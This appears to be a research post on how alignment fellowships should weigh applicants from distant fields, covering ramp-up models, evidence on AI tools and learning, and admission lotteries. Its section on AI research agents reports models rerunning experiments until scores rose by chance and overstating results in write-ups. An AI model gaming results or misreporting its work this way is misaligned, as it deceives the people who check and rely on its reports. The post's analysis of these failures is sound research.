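The answer depends most on the physicist's strength, which is also the input we know least about. At a strength of 1.2 she needs 6.5 years to catch up, and at 1 she stays a year behind permanently. A strength of 1.5 is generous for researchers from distant fields as a group. Students who changed subject before their doctorates took longer to finish and did no better work, and the pivot penalty suggests that a scientist's first papers after a large move are usually worse. That value is easier to defend for a particular physicist who has an exceptional record or a method that the team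 lacks.

Nobody knows the useful time either, but a programme can still choose between candidates. Suppose the useful time is either two years or ten. Choosing the physicist loses 0.75 if it is two and gains 3.25 if it is ten, so she is the better choice if the chance of ten years is above about 19 percent. Work done under the shorter deadline might matter more, but if the two cases are equally likely, it would have to matter more than four times as much to reverse the choice.

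Departures hurt the group that learns more slowly. If 20 percent of both groups leave each year, the break-even point moves from 3.5 years to about 4.6. If a third of both groups leave each year, the physicists never catch up, because losing a third of them during their extra year of learning cancels their 50 percent advantage. Departures hurt the physicists more if only they leave, which is possible because they have another field to return to. If a quarter of them leave before they finish ramping up and all the engineers stay, the break-even point is 9.5 years.

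### Variety and mentors' time

The same calculation can include mentoring time. Suppose a recruit takes up a tenth of a senior researcher's time during ramp-up, and the senior researcher is worth three engineers. Mentoring then uses 0.15 engineer-years for the engineer and 0.45 for the physicist, and the break-even point rises to 4.1 years.

Variety counts in the physicist's favour if everyone on the existing team would try the same approach. Valuing it at half a year of an engineer's work lowers the break-even point to 3.1 years, even after accounting for mentoring. If she is no stronger than the engineer, her variety has to be worth at least 1.3 years of an engineer's work, which is a lot to assume for an uncertain benefit.

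A selector who has already rated the physicist at 1.5 because she will bring new ideas shouldn't add a bonus for variety, since that would count the same benefit twice. Any bonus should also shrink as a programme admits more people like her, because the fourth physicist adds much less variety than the first.

### AI assistance and the cost of entry

AI tools might give the most help to the person with the most to learn. If they only cut the physicist's ramp-up from eighteen months to nine, the break-even point falls from 3.5 years to 1.25. But the engineer has the same tools, and if his ramp-up also halves, to three months, the break-even point is 1.75 years. AI could also do some of the mathematics that made the physicist valuable. With both ramp-ups halved and her strength reduced to 1.2, the break-even point is 3.25 years, close to the original 3.5. Faster AI progress may also shorten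 the time in which their work is useful.

Some evidence suggests that scientists now find it easier to enter new fields. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. In 2022, 30.4 percent of authors published in a field new to them. By 2025 the share was 35.5 percent, compared with about 29 percent had the earlier trend continued. Established authors' average pivot size rose from 0.223 to 0.256, while junior authors' barely changed. We would expect this pattern if AI helps people who already know how to do research and lack only knowledge of the new field.

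We might also see this if adventurous scientists simply like new tools. Authors whose papers showed the most signs of AI writing had already ranged more widely before 2023, though the gap then grew. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.5 million papers from five disciplines and found that most earlier trends had continued with few detectable breaks. It measured features of papers rather than individual careers, so both findings can be right. Neither shows whether the people who moved did good work.

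An experiment at IG, a British financial technology company, addresses the question of distance more directly. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, compared web analysts, who regularly write articles for the company's site, with marketing specialists and with data scientists and software developers. Each participant outlined an article and then wrote it, with or without an AI tool. Outsource Accelerator's *AI helps employees learn faster but hits an ‘expertise wall’* gives the sample as 78 employees.

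With AI, all three groups produced outlines of about the same quality. The marketing specialists also matched the analysts at writing the article, but the data scientists and developers did not. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) uses interviews held after the experiment to explain this gap. The technical staff edited the AI's drafts as though they were writing technical documentation and often made them worse, for instance by cutting the calls to action that this kind of article needs. The groups were small, so finding no difference between them is weak evidence that none exists, but the explanation of the technical staff's mistakes is convincing.

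Coding looks more favourable to outsiders. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, a program that writes and runs code on a user's instructions. Among sessions that produced code, 34 percent of those run by people in software occupations had a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, compared with 29 percent for people in other occupations. Knowing the subject of the task made a larger difference. Users the analysis rated as novices at the task succeeded in 15 percent of sessions, and those rated intermediate or better in 28 to 33 percent. When something went wrong, novices gave up without producing any code 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

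A model judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, so a smooth session may have made its user look more expert. If the pattern is real, a working knowledge of the subject brings most of the benefit and mastery adds little, which is good news for recruits from distant fields. A few months of study might be enough for them to get most of what the tools offer.

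The outsiders probably did better at coding because code is easier to check. A lawyer can run a script and see whether it finds the missing clauses, but a data scientist who deletes the sentence that would have sold the product has no similar way to find out. Alignment research includes both kinds of task. A physicist can use an AI agent to help get an experiment running, and she will see whether it runs, but she will find it much harder to tell whether it measures deception or only a habit of phrasing.

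### Output without understanding

Ramp-up also includes both the time until a newcomer can produce something and the time until she understands the field well enough to choose and check her own work, and AI may affect the two differently. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. They didn't finish significantly faster than the others, and they scored lower on a quiz about the library. Their average was 50 percent, against 67 percent for the others, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*.

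How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Those who had it write code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86 percent on the quiz, while those who kept asking it to fix their errors averaged 24 percent. These groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may just have been more curious. The assistant was also an old model. A modern agent would surely have saved time, but it might have taught people even less, since it would have left them less to do. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports repeated evidence from controlled experiments that AI can raise people's immediate performance while leaving their later unaided skill flat or lower, although the outcome varies a lot with the design of the interaction.

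So nine months is a plausible time for learning to produce results, but a less plausible one for learning to understand them. People running a programme who see a physicist doing experiments in her second month could easily conclude too early that she has finished learning.

### Judging what an AI system produces

A sceptic would say that a newcomer can't judge AI output in a field she doesn't know. Evidence from biology partly supports this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial involving laboratory work, found that AI helped novices get further but did not make them more likely to finish. The researchers suggest that novices may fail to recognise wrong answers. On computer-based tasks, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert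 scores. But AI systems working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so a newcomer can score well with AI while making its answers worse.

The objection matters more because AI research agents still lack judgement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing for experiments. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data in tables no longer resembles the data a model was trained on. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6.

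Both agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the authors had started with, but dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and pointed out many of the faults the human graders later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to the same questions, so they may have been harsh, but that is unlikely to explain such low scores.

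Agents can also mislead the people who rely on them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The better model achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until their scores improved by chance, and both overstated the results in their write-ups, so someone had to check everything.

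A researcher from a distant field would probably notice some of these faults. One of Kirgis's graders complained that the agent had picked its examples by hand and used a measure that might be circular. The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal could work. An experimental psychologist could have made all of these complaints in her first week, as could a physicist who had spent years separating real effects from noise. Either could also have objected to rerunning an experiment until it gives a good number. But one grader also saw that the agent's paper largely repeated earlier work, which only someone who knew that literature could have recognized.

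This suggests that people selecting applicants should give less weight than before to skill at machine-learning engineering, because agents now supply much of it. They should give more weight to skill at finding flaws in experiments, wherever the applicant learned it, and about the same weight to knowledge of the field's literature.

These limits may not last. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. The newest models still fall short in ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Even so, a programme should expect to make yearly revisions to the weight it gives adjacent experience.

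### Different weights for different work

The model can be turned into a discount. Two applicants are equally good choices when their total contributions match, so a programme should multiply the slower learner's expected strength by

(*T* − her ramp-up) / (*T* − the other applicant's ramp-up).

For the physicist and the engineer, this ratio is 0.33 if the useful time is two years, 0.78 if it is five and 0.89 if it is ten. MATS's multiplier for distant experience is 0.71 times its multiplier for adjacent experience, which on these inputs would be right for a useful time of 3.9 years.

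A single discount can't be right for every kind of work, because the engineer doesn't always have the shorter ramp-up. The next table assumes four years of useful time and, again, illustrative ramp-ups.

| Work | Faster to start | Slower to start | Multiplier for the slower applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on language models | Machine-learning engineer, 0.5 years | Physicist, 1.5 years | 0.71 |
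| Theory of debate | Complexity theorist, 0.75 years | Machine-learning engineer, 2.5 years | 0.46 |
| Studies of human judges | Experimental psychologist, 0.5 years | Machine-learning engineer, 1.5 years | 0.71 |

If AI tools halve the physicist's ramp-up time but don't change the engineer's, the physicist's multiplier for experimental work rises to 0.93. In theory and social science, a programme that gives machine-learning experience its usual weight may favour the wrong people.

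But a programme with ten theorists and five social scientists in a cohort will never have enough of either to learn whether its weights are correct. Separate weights also give staff more numbers to adjust in favour of applicants they already like. Fixing the weights before reading any applications would help, as would using a few broad tracks rather than many narrow ones.

Method and subject knowledge should get separate scores. If research ability gets a single score, a physicist who designs excellent experiments but knows nothing about language models can look the same as an engineer who is mediocre at both. One way to test method is to give applicants a flawed report written by an AI agent, explain the terms they need, and ask which fault is fatal. Another part of the test would cover earlier work and practical pitfalls. But method and subject knowledge are hard to separate. A logical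 design can still fail in practice, as Schraagen's taste tests showed, and a grader who sees a naive mistake may mark down everything else. Using different graders for the two parts, and reports whose faults are already known, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

### Trial tasks, partners and money

A short period of study before the trial task would make the comparison fairer and show how fast people learn. Finalists could get two weeks of pay, a reading list and someone to answer questions, then attempt a small piece of research.

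The test needs a part without AI. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer-science students built a small web game. Novices with a coding agent wrote code as accurate as the experts' code but understood it less well, which only showed when the students answered questions about their own programs. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examined the records of 10,419 competitive programmers, and its results fit the idea that contests without AI separate people who learned with AI's help from people who let it do the work. A programme could allow every tool during the task and then spend half an hour asking each finalist to explain and defend her work.

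Two weeks is a lot to ask of applicants. A hundred finalists would work for almost four years in total, and most would then be rejected. The task also favors people who learn quickly at the start, while the case for a researcher from a distant field depends on how good she will be after a year and a half. The task is best used to rule out people who make no progress, with a researcher's earlier record as evidence of how far she might go.

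The obvious way to address the problem of judgement is to pair each distant recruit with someone who knows the field. A physicist can see that an agent's sample is too small, but she may need her partner to tell her that somebody ran the same experiment last year. If the partner is an ordinary researcher of strength 1 who gives up a fifth of his time during her ramp-up, the pairing makes up for his lost time once it shortens that ramp-up by about nine weeks. But if he also teaches her which questions are worth asking, she may lose her independence, and the programme may end up with another insider who took longer to train. To guard against this, she could write down her own approach before they start and keep some of her time for it.

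Grants need to last longer than recruits take to become productive. On the illustrative numbers, a one-year grant to the physicist pays only for learning, a two-year grant yields 0.75 engineer-years of work, and a three-year grant yields 2.25. A funder might object that long grants are hard to stop, and that the same money could fund three engineers for a year each. Those engineers would produce only 1.5 engineer-years of work during their grants, but if other organisations then hired them, they would keep contributing at no further cost to the funder. Long grants therefore make most sense for people whom nobody else will pay to learn. The funder could promise three years and review the work after one, judging whether the recruit now understands why the obvious ideas fail rather than how much she has published.

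A programme could also reserve a share of its places, perhaps a tenth, for applicants from distant fields. This protects them from selectors who unconsciously prefer familiar work, and gives the programme some cases to learn from. But if the existing scores are fair, reserving places means turning away better people, and applicants will soon learn to describe their backgrounds as distant. A minimum standard would limit the damage if the programme is willing to leave reserved places empty. Reserving places for a few years could be a reasonable way to find out whether the scores are unfair, but a permanent policy is hard to justify without evidence that they are.

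### A lottery near the cut-off

A programme can find out whether it gives adjacent experience the right weight by admitting some applicants at random. It would admit the strongest applicants and reject the weakest as usual, then choose by lottery among those just above and below the cut-off. Applicants from adjacent and distant fields would enter separate lotteries so that enough of each get in. Several years later, people who don't know the applicants' backgrounds would grade their work.

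The random draw stops selectors from admitting only the physicists who impress them in ways the score doesn't record. If fellows from distant fields then do better than fellows from adjacent fields with the same score, the programme can reduce its discount on distant experience before the next draw. If they do worse, it can increase the discount.

The people who lose the draw are also useful as a comparison group, as the rejected finalists were in the cancer prevention fellowship. Suppose graders rate contributions to alignment out of 10. Engineers who got in average 6 and engineers who lost average 5, because most of those who lost found other jobs in the field. Physicists who got in average 5 and physicists who lost average 1, because most of those who lost went back to physics. The admitted engineers did better work than the admitted physicists, but the programme added 1 point for each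 engineer and 4 for each physicist. If the programme had compared only its fellows, it would have concluded that it should admit fewer physicists.

When a programme grades people matters as much as how it grades them. In the model, the engineer leads 1.5 to 0.75 after two years, but the physicist leads 5.25 to 4.5 after five. A programme that graded everyone at the end of the fellowship would conclude that it had overvalued physicists, even if it had undervalued them. It could instead grade people at two years and again at five, including those who have left the field.

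It is difficult to hide researchers' backgrounds from graders, since a physicist's paper may read like a physics paper. Somebody could restate each result in a standard form, although that might hide what was original about it. Expert grades are also noisy. Kirgis and colleagues describe two tests by the NeurIPS conference in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. About half the variation in scores was subjective, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again.

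That noise means the test needs more people. With perfect grading, a programme would need about 63 fellows from each background for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. If half the variation in grades is noise, it would need about 126 from each with one grader per fellow, or 84 with the average of three independent graders. Measuring what the programme adds for each background requires comparing lottery winners and losers from both, and each of those four groups must be about twice as large. A programme that filled 20 places by lottery in each cohort, half from each background, would need nine cohorts just to compare its fellows, even with three graders. By then AI tools would have changed what newcomers have to learn. Several programmes could get an answer much sooner by running the same lottery and sharing graders.

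Applications predict later performance so poorly that luck already decides many of these cases. Some applicants will still think it unfair to lose a place in an open draw, but the programme would at least learn something from it.
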